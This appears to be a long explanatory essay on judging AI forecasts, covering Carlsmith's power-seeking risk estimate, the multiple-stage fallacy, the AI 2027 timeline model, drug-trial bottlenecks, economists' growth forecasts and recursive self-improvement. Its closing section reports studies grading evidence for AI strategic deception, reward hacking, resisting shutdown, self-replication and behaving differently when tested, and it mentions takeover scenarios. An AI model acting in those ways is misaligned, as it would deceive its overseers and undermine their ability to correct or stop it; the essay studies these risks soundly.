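His reasons matter more than the exact figures. He gave the third premise only 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and because companies that deploy a dangerous system risk lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. He gave the fifth 40% because $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human power. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

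Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. But when he put low and then high estimates into every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The range is wide because small changes compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures in the table, which few readers would notice, raises the result from 5% to 12%. So when he raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022, he could have done so without changing his mind much about any single premise.

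The table also makes it easier to compare predictions. Amodei's prediction assumes that powerful AI exists, so it is fairer to compare it with a probability that assumes the same. Leaving out Carlsmith's first premise gives such a probability, about 8%.

### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Some people think this way of estimating produces numbers that are much too low. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

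Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People multiply the chances of each stage on its own, instead of its chances given that all the earlier stages succeeded. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so anybody can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Trump's victory alone wouldn't prove much, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because by then Silver's numbers didn't reflect what Trump's first four successes revealed about him.

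Here is how the first mistake works, with made-up numbers. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that disaster takes three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if safety is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%. The correct answer is about 36.5%, the average of the chance of all three steps if safety is hard (73%) and if it is easy (0.1%). It is higher because once the first step has happened, safety is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance and, if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

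Soares makes the same complaint about the 5% figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that trying to sound reasonably unsure at every step will push almost any answer towards 1 in 64 with six steps, and towards 1 in 8 with three. His quick estimates gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three steps and 69% with six, so the number of steps affected his answer far less than his disagreement with Carlsmith about the world did.

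Carlsmith anticipated some of this. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance because he already had the longer version in mind and was trying to be consistent with it, and he says himself that the exercise doesn't do much to remove bias. He also estimated the chance that people avoid catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares rightly objects that this is the same calculation. Humanity is safe in that version if any one of the six steps fails, so a long list still makes catastrophe look unlikely.

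In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes, because he thinks that many routes lead there and that avoiding it requires several difficult things to go right. In his example, humanity survives only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take safety seriously. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't his real numbers, but they show how much the estimate depends on which outcome requires the long list of conditions.

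There are good replies. Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that calling something a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One of them recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, which tested people's ability to predict world events, used the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of a person who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats him, where multiplying really is the right way to estimate the chance. If a single cause, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, affects several steps, he would make that cause a separate premise.

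*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that counting many routes can also mislead. Suppose somebody lists ten separate ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a seemingly cautious 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 65%. If the true chance of each were 1%, the combined chance would be under 10%. People who hesitate to give anything less than a 10% chance could therefore overestimate the danger just by listing more routes.

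So the product rule is sound, and the dispute is about the numbers people put into it. A useful precaution is to list what must happen for a catastrophe, separately list what must happen to avoid one, and estimate the probability of each outcome from its own list. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so somebody who gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival has made a mistake. They will probably learn more from looking for it than from either figure.

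### The same arithmetic for the hopeful example

Critics rarely apply this method to optimistic predictions. *Beyond Catastrophe*, a forum essay, criticizes Carlsmith's framework for overlooking equally large benefits, but predictions of benefits also depend on premises whose probabilities must be multiplied. Amodei's prediction has six premises, and he didn't give a probability for any of them, so the numbers here are only illustrations.

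Like Amodei, we can take the arrival of powerful AI as given, and use Carlsmith's 80% for the premise that people deploy it widely. Carlsmith's figures also imply a 26% chance (40% × 65%) of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking, which leaves 74% for the premise that the AI does what people want. That 74% favors Amodei's prediction because it ignores deliberate misuse. Together, these two premises have a 59% chance (80% × 74%). The other three premises are that discoveries become ten times as frequent, trials take about a year, and the treatments reach patients in time.

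| Chance given to each of the last three premises | Chance of the hopeful prediction, once powerful AI exists |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 90% | 43% |

Even a reader who is 90% sure of each remaining premise should think the full prediction will probably fail. It could still be more likely than the grim prediction, which has about an 8% chance on Carlsmith's figures. The comparison is rough, because his figures cover the decades up to 2070 and Amodei's timetable is 5 to 10 years.

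Yudkowsky's objection also applies here. Amodei argues that very effective drugs get through trials quickly, so if AI multiplies discoveries, fast trials become more likely too. Specialised AI tools might also defeat many diseases without anybody building "powerful AI". A reader who thinks that long chains understate the danger from AI must therefore accept that they understate its benefits.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

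People who read a story instead of a list of premises tend to make the opposite mistake. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high.

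The longer story can't be the more likely one, because every future with both an invasion and a break in relations is also a future with a break in relations. But the invasion supplies a reason for the break and makes the story easier to picture. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment still shows that added detail can raise an estimate when it should lower it, even among professional forecasters.

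*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people reportedly fail to multiply probabilities along a chain of steps. Someone who has just imagined several steps succeeding may expect the next one to succeed too, which is sensible if the steps share a cause but mistaken if they are independent.

Predictions about AI are often detailed stories. Soares describes microscopic machines that spread into every human bloodstream and then kill everybody at once. This must be less likely than the claim that AI kills everybody somehow. A reader who thinks such machines are impossible has ruled out one route but not the broader claim, and Soares names other routes, including hacking and biotechnology. Similarly, a story about an AI that designs a particular cancer vaccine in 2031 may be more persuasive than the claim that AI will defeat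 most cancer by 2036, but it can't be more probable if the vaccine is only one way to do that.

### When the argument is a computer model

Some forecasters put their premises into a computer program, where they are harder to see. The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), examines the model's code.

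One part of the model uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The modellers set the 2025 horizon at 15 minutes for 80% reliability and asked how soon it would reach the level of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put that level at 10 years of working time. The modellers gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

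Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. This is a geometric series, and even if it never ends, its sum is finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore doubles infinitely often within 40 months.

| Doublings | Months passed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 26 | 256 hours |
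| 20 | 35 | About 30 years |
| 50 | 39.8 | About 32 billion years |

The sum doesn't depend on how long a task the AI can do at the start. An AI that could only manage one-second tasks would take about 26 months to reach 15 minutes, but it would still reach infinity in month 40. If a year means round-the-clock work, it would reach Lifland's 10-year threshold for a superhuman coder after about 38 months, compared with 34 for today's AI, which starts at 15 minutes. Starting with tasks 900 times shorter therefore adds less than four months.

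The model's own central value for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which means the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. According to titotal, when a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal accepts that a curve reaching infinity could be a fair approximation over a short period, and the model switches to another method once the AI passes the threshold. But if the answer hardly depends on how good AI is now, it must come mostly from the assumption that doubling times shrink. The original model fixed the shrinkage at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty and, according to titotal, no explanation of the choice.

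One argument the modellers gave for the curve implies slower progress. They noted that companies now release finished models sooner, reportedly after one month for Grok 3 compared with seven for GPT-4, and took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. But if GPT-4 was ready long before its release, the gap between the two models was longer, and progress slower, than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

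Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo conceded other mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but called their model the least bad one available. They still thought some acceleration plausible, because going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 years is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They didn't want to leave out an important factor just because nobody had data on it, and they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

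Other readers were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models* argues that imperfect models are useful, though its author had set the chance of this kind of acceleration to roughly zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have a point that a forecaster can't wait for perfect data, but a model's dates aren't reliable just because it is the least bad one available. Their model is mainly useful for showing readers how much depends on the shrinking doubling times, so they can ask what supports that assumption. Any model, hopeful or grim, can be tested the same way, by changing one input by a large amount and seeing whether the answer moves. If an economist's model predicted an end to poverty by 2040 whether AI raised output by 1% or by 50%,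 the prediction would have to come from some other assumption.

### What consistency cannot show

A good novel would pass every test in this section because its events are consistent and follow from one another, yet none of them happened. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) describes a scenario's "logic" as the reason its elements fit together, which planners find by making a story from them. It quotes Herman Kahn, who pioneered the method, as warning that a scenario is not "a predictive device". He thought that even unrealistic scenarios could be useful in a discussion, if only because they let people point out what is unrealistic about them. Haqq-Misra and colleagues likewise assign no likelihood to the futures that passed their test.

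A prediction can be consistent without even being possible. A railway timetable can be free of clashes and still have a train cover 300 miles in ten minutes, and finding that fault requires knowing how fast trains can go.

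## Checking the prediction against what is already known

Readers can check predictions about AI against what is already known in physics, biology, economics and history. A commuter can check a timetable the same way. A train listed as covering 300 miles in ten minutes would have to average 1,800 miles an hour, several times the speed of any train in service, so the commuter can reject the timetable without going to the station.

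A conflict with physics counts against a prediction much more than a conflict with history does. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the law of conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. A prediction that requires such a machine therefore can't come true. History can't rule out a prediction in this way, because unprecedented things do happen, but supporters of a prediction that conflicts with history should explain why the future will differ from the past. Neither the cures Amodei predicts nor the loss of human power Carlsmith warns of would break a known law of physics, so most of the checking has to come from the other three fields.

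### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the predicted event to suggest how often such events happen. Our commuter used one when she noted that the 8:10 had been late on 14 of the last 20 working days. But if tomorrow is the Monday after a storm, and the train ran on time on all three such Mondays this year, those Mondays resemble tomorrow more closely, though three mornings are very little evidence. Narrowing the class usually gives closer matches but fewer cases, and no formula determines how narrow it should be.

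The choice matters a great deal for AI, because sensible people have picked very different classes.

| Reference class | What usually happened | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers | Large economic gains took decades | Slow change, with people in control |
| Predictions of doom | The disaster didn't come, or was much smaller | The grim prediction is probably wrong |
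| Jumps in growth, such as farming and industry | Economies began to grow many times faster | Change far faster than anyone alive has seen |
| Meetings between societies of very unequal power | The weaker side often lost its land and independence | The grim prediction is a serious worry |

Predictions of doom have a poor record. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and far fewer did. But the record on human extinction would look reassuring however great the danger had been, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Disasters that people survive are a fairer test, and experts did foresee some of those, including a pandemic. Anyone who counts failed warnings should also count failed promises, such as the 1954 prediction by the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that electricity would be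 "too cheap to meter".

The best way to choose a class is to find out what caused the outcome in the past cases and whether the same cause is present now. Electricity raised productivity slowly because owners had to redesign their factories, so it is a good precedent if organisations must also rebuild themselves to use AI. The main objection is that earlier technologies gave workers better tools, whereas AI might do the workers' jobs itself, including the job of inventing things. Someone who accepts that objection will find the jumps in growth more relevant. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view makes predictions more accurate in at least some fields, but the outside view can't determine which class AI belongs to. If several defensible classes give different answers, precedent alone can't show that a prediction is probable.

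### Would the pattern have held anyway?

Some predictions extend a historical pattern without explaining what causes it, which makes their assumptions hard to examine. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual resiliency test for such predictions. The reader imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. If it wouldn't have, then either the pattern depended heavily on luck or the reader's understanding of history is wrong.

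Their first case is a model by the economist Robin Hanson. He treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to predict when the next one will come and how fast it will be. He argues that it will come from AI, or at least from artificial copies of human brains. But the earlier revolutions could easily have come at other times. A different climate might have confined early humans to a few regions and changed the dates of hunting and farming. Industry might have begun with the ancient Greeks, though probably more slowly, or it might have begun much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Features of modern society that could have been different may also make AI much easier or harder to build. The model therefore either conflicts with the usual understanding of history or depends on accidents far more than it appears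 to.

Moore's law does much better. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of anything that would reliably break this trend in computer chips, provided that technological civilisation survived. The law arguably also needs a free market. If so, the test has revealed a hidden assumption, and anyone extending the law should check that the market will last.

The test has limits, because nobody can rerun history and two historians might disagree about the coal. A failure weakens Hanson's timetable more than the broader idea that growth can jump. A trend can also pass the test and still end. Transistors, for example, can't shrink below the size of an atom. But the test is useful for any trend in AI. Researchers train AI systems on chips that manufacturers first developed for video games, so if people had been less interested in games, today's systems might have arrived years later.

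### Effort and new ideas

In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and the United States did it in 1969. In 1971 President Nixon signed a law that greatly expanded cancer research, and cancer is still a leading cause of death. Both projects had money and talent, but engineers already knew the physics of getting to the Moon when Kennedy made his proposal, while doctors in 1971 didn't understand how most cancers arise.

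People can solve some problems by effort, because they can list most of the remaining steps, estimate how long each will take and divide the work. Other problems need new ideas, and until somebody has them, nobody knows how many steps are left. A date is much easier to defend for the first kind of problem, so when a prediction includes a date, it is worth checking whether its supporters can say what remains to be done.

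AI may help much more with some kinds of work than with others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect it to speed up AI research most where answers are easy to check. For example, a change meant to make existing software run faster is easier to check than a design for a new type of model. The possible improvement can also be limited. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of work can make it more than twice as fast.

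The hopeful prediction contains both kinds of problem. Testing thousands of known compounds against a known virus mostly takes effort, but slowing human ageing probably takes ideas that nobody has had. Amodei can reply that people are slow to find ideas even when the facts are available, as with the 25-year wait for CRISPR, so more talent should produce more ideas. That is reasonable, but we still can't count how many ideas are missing. The grim prediction has the same difficulty, because companies can hire more testers if AI safety only takes more testing, but they may not find a new idea in time if it needs one.

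### The hopeful example and its slowest step

Amodei's timetable of 5 to 10 years has to cover every stage of developing a drug, and the slowest stage limits how much the whole process can speed up. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 4 in the laboratory, 7 in clinical trials and 1 with the regulator. These are round numbers, but developing a drug commonly takes a decade or more.

| | Laboratory | Trials | Approval | Total | Speed-up |
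|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 7 years | 1 year | 12 years | 1× |
| Laboratory work 10 times as fast | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 | 1.4× |
| Laboratory work instant | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.5× |
| Laboratory work 10 times as fast, one-year trials, three-month approval | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 7.3× |

The general formula, which programmers know as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

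Here p is the share of the total time taken by the steps that speed up, and s is how many times faster those steps become. If steps that take a third of the time become ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely intelligent AI in the laboratory would raise this only to 1.5.

Researchers can run many trials at once, so AI could still multiply the number of new drugs. But the trials would compete for patients, and the drugs would become available together after a long wait. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow and trials still took as long as they do now, the first drugs it designed would reach patients in about eight years, near the end of Amodei's timetable. His prediction therefore depends heavily on faster trials.

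Statistics support part of his argument that trials are slow because most drugs barely work, since more effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients. By a standard formula, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group to detect a drug that cuts this to 9%, but only about 135 to detect one that cuts it to 2%.

They wouldn't always make trials shorter. The COVID vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers may have to give it to healthy people in their sixties and wait to see who falls ill. They could use an early sign of the disease instead, but they would first need evidence that the sign predicts the illness. So one-year trials are plausible for infections and for drugs that visibly shrink tumours,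 but much harder to imagine for preventing Alzheimer's or extending life to 150.

Data are another limit. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it before researchers have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. An AI might predict the danger from the drug's chemistry, but it would need good data on similar drugs. Cunningham and colleagues think fast progress could be very uneven, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry and slow advances in messier fields. Medicine draws on both kinds of field, since a computer can help design a molecule but the molecule must then work in sick people.

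### Growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. If AI made half of all work ten times as productive, but people needed the results of both halves in fixed proportion, total output would rise by only about 80%. Many economists therefore expect less from AI than its makers do.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

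- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

The economists on average gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The AI specialists gave the rapid scenario 16% and the superforecasters gave it 13%. Participants then forecast the yearly growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. These are the median forecasts:

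| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025–2029**, slow | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| All scenarios considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **2045–2049**, slow | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| All scenarios considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, which resembles Amodei's powerful AI, the economists forecast growth within the range Americans have seen before. US growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Small differences in growth do add up over time, and the forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under the economists' overall expectations. Karger and colleagues contrast these forecasts with Amodei's essay and with talk of 30% growth.

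The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. The most optimistic fifth of participants tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of this.

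The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the economists' typical range ran from 1% to 7% growth. One economist feared that humanity could lose control of AI, which might destroy most of civilisation. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about how far AI will progress explained 0.3% of the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about its effects at a given level of progress explained 16%. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. These results contradict Tom Cunningham's earlier claim that people disagree mainly about AI's future abilities. Part of the gap between 0.3% and 16% could arise because participants imagined different things when they read the same scenario.

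The study has other weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. The survey website also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. And GDP is a poor measure of Amodei's prediction, because a cheap pill that prevented cancer might add little to GDP while sparing millions of people. The survey also covered well-being more directly. Americans currently rate their lives at about 6.7 out of 10, and the median economist expected 6.5 in 2050 under rapid progress, slightly lower than under slow progress. That fits poorly with a utopia, though nobody has much experience of forecasting happiness 25 years ahead.

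Other forecasts vary much more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade with an estimate derived from the economist Daron Acemoglu's work, in which AI adds 0.12 percentage points. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modelled the years to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double an economy in about five years. The extreme scenario illustrates what the model can produce and isn't a forecast to compare with the survey's medians, but it does show that similar AI abilities can lead to very different outcomes under different assumptions about how economies absorb AI.

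### Can AI run away with its own improvement?

Growth figures can't settle the grim prediction, because Yudkowsky has said he expects growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. His view depends more on how AI could become so powerful. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Carlsmith's argument doesn't require such an explosion, but a sudden leap in ability would give people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

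In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported well enough. He divides it into three claims: the general intelligence of AI grows, its growth accelerates, and the acceleration causes a sharp break in human history. The dispute is mostly about the acceleration.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, calls the difficulty of improving a system its "recalcitrance". If AI improves itself, the effort going into those improvements grows as it becomes more capable, and the outcome depends on whether the work also gets harder.

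| When ability doubles, further improvement becomes | Pace of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half as hard | Quadruples | Ability becomes infinite in a finite time |
| No harder | Doubles | Steady percentage growth |
| Twice as hard | Stays the same | Equal gains each year, so percentage growth falls |

Bostrom considered the first case and supported it by suggesting that the intelligence of such systems had doubled every 18 months. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, Thorstad answers that computer hardware improved enormously over the last fifty years but brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so improvement has been getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research.

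AI research differs from agriculture because better AI can help improve AI, whereas a better tractor doesn't help anyone invent tractors. But this feedback doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computing power, energy, data, hardware, slow experiments and human decisions as possible limits. Researchers have to measure the feedback to know how strong it is.

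Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough estimate in September 2026. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Then they worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or computing power:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI methods had both roughly tripled each year, so they assumed that 1% more effort eventually makes the methods 1% more efficient.
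2. Across past models, a 1% gain in efficiency was worth about 0.065 of a point on the index.
3. A one-point gain therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065) to produce another one-point gain.

The actual figure is based on a report that Anthropic's engineers felt four times as productive with Claude. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which leads to another 0.35, and the total levels off at about 2.4 points, so AI speeds up its own development but not enough to cause runaway growth.

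This result is fragile. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and if they were only twice as productive, the figure would be about 4%. But the threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues mention an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

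*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives two reasons to read such trends cautiously. Feedback could become self-amplifying before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could be rapid without self-amplification. Companies that share improvements could also reach self-amplification together even if none would reach it alone. Self-amplification might later end if further improvements become harder to make.

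Thorstad's objection therefore seems strong against the claim that an explosion must follow once AI can improve itself, but weaker against the possibility of a shorter burst of progress. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI in ways that matter for safety. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become much better at research tasks with checkable answers without gaining the broader abilities on which economic change depends. If a burst produced only this kind of improvement, the resulting system might fall short of both Carlsmith's and Amodei's thresholds.

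### Testing the moderate example

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's forecast fits existing knowledge best. Most of the economists in the Karger study also expected decades of gradual change, and expected generative AI to assist only 10% of working hours by 2030. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a person can expect AI to advance quickly and still expect the economy to change slowly.

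But the economists and the two computer scientists based their view partly on the same precedent, electricity, so their agreement is less impressive than if they had started from different evidence. We can also apply a version of the counterfactual test to this precedent. A country that built its first factories after the invention of the electric motor would have had no old factories to redesign, so the 40-year delay might have been much shorter there. AI falls between these cases, because people can use it on computers they already own, but hospitals, courts and banks still have to change their rules and routines.

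The moderate forecast is that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will stay in control of it. Slow adoption across the economy would support the first claim but wouldn't establish the second, because a single company or army could deploy a dangerous system while most businesses were still deciding whether to buy AI.

### When existing knowledge is wrong

Checking predictions against existing knowledge favours forecasts that resemble the past, so it can reject a correct prediction of something new. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an airliner that carried ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same month, and atomic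 bombs destroyed two cities twelve years later.

Rutherford was wrong despite his expertise, and experts can also err in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, would have seemed the most reliable source on its future. But those scientists' forecasts were wildly inaccurate, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised the field, was very perceptive.

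When someone claims that a prediction is impossible, it helps to check whether the claim relies on a law of physics or only on the fact that nobody yet knows how to do it. The engineer and the physicist had good reasons to think that nobody knew how to build a larger aeroplane or start a chain reaction, but no law of physics prevented either. Objections to fast clinical trials or to runaway self-improvement are mostly of the second kind, so they can make a prediction less plausible but can't rule it out. Still, the failure of some claims of impossibility doesn't make every bold prediction credible. Scientists who said that perpetual motion machines would never work have been right every time, because such machines would break the laws of physics.

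## Grading the evidence offered on each side

A prediction that fits existing knowledge still needs evidence of its own, and that evidence has to be graded. Supporters of utopian and dystopian predictions can both cite experiments with striking results. But even a careful experiment can be poor evidence for a prediction if it tested something slightly different or took place in conditions unlike those the prediction describes.

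*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of questions for grading such experiments. It applies them to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what an AI system does. The questions aren't specific to bad outcomes, so readers can also apply them to evidence for the hopeful prediction.

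### Three questions about each study

Uuk and colleagues adapted their questions from a framework for judging AI tests by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025). Suppose a railway company advertises that 95% of its trains are on time. Our commuter might ask about three things:

- Construct validity: does the figure measure what the company claims it measures? If staff record when trains leave the depot, it doesn't measure punctuality at her station.
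- Content validity: does it cover all the important parts of punctuality? It doesn't if the company leaves out cancelled trains.
- External validity: does it hold outside the conditions in which staff collected it? A figure from August may not hold in November, when there are leaves on the line.

Tests of AI can be misleading. A model that correctly answers questions about itself may be relying on answers memorised from a published test instead of self-knowledge. A test of persuasion may cover only one kind of conversation. A model that misbehaves in an invented office may not do so in a real one.

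For each question, a study gets one of three scores. "Reasonable" means any concerns are minor or the researchers dealt with them well. "Proceed with caution" means the findings are suggestive, but nobody should take them at face value. "Insufficient" means the problems are too serious for the findings to support the claim. Under the written rubric, for example, a study scores "insufficient" on external validity if the researchers tested one model in one scenario, or if the model probably behaved as it did because it recognised the test.

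### From scores to a grade

The three scores and the direction of the finding then determine the study's grade.

| Scores on the three questions | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

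A grade rates how well a study supports a particular claim, so the same study can be decent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

Further rules combine the grades of individual studies into a grade for each property. A property is highly plausible if at least one study earned that grade and no study graded above speculative points the other way. It is weakly plausible if that is the best grade any study earned and most of the evidence points the same way. It is speculative if every study is speculative, or if studies of similar quality are about evenly split.

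These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a claim will come true, so a claim that Uuk and colleagues call "highly plausible" may still be unlikely. They also admit that the label "speculative" can apply both to a study that found a behaviour in an artificial setting and to a study that found nothing.

### What the 19 studies found

Uuk and colleagues read several accounts of how people could lose control of AI, including Carlsmith's, and listed eight properties that such accounts treat as necessary. They chose 19 studies that tested for these properties. Some studies tested for more than one property, so there were 25 study-property pairs. Three of the authors scored every pair separately and settled disagreements by majority vote.

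| Property | What it means | Study assessments | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Making plans, using tools and pursuing goals without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the rewards used for training | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
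| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that gave good results in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself without help | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in, and using that knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |

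Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible", which sums up the evidence for the separate properties. They did not estimate how likely the properties are to occur together, because nobody has a tested model of how they combine.

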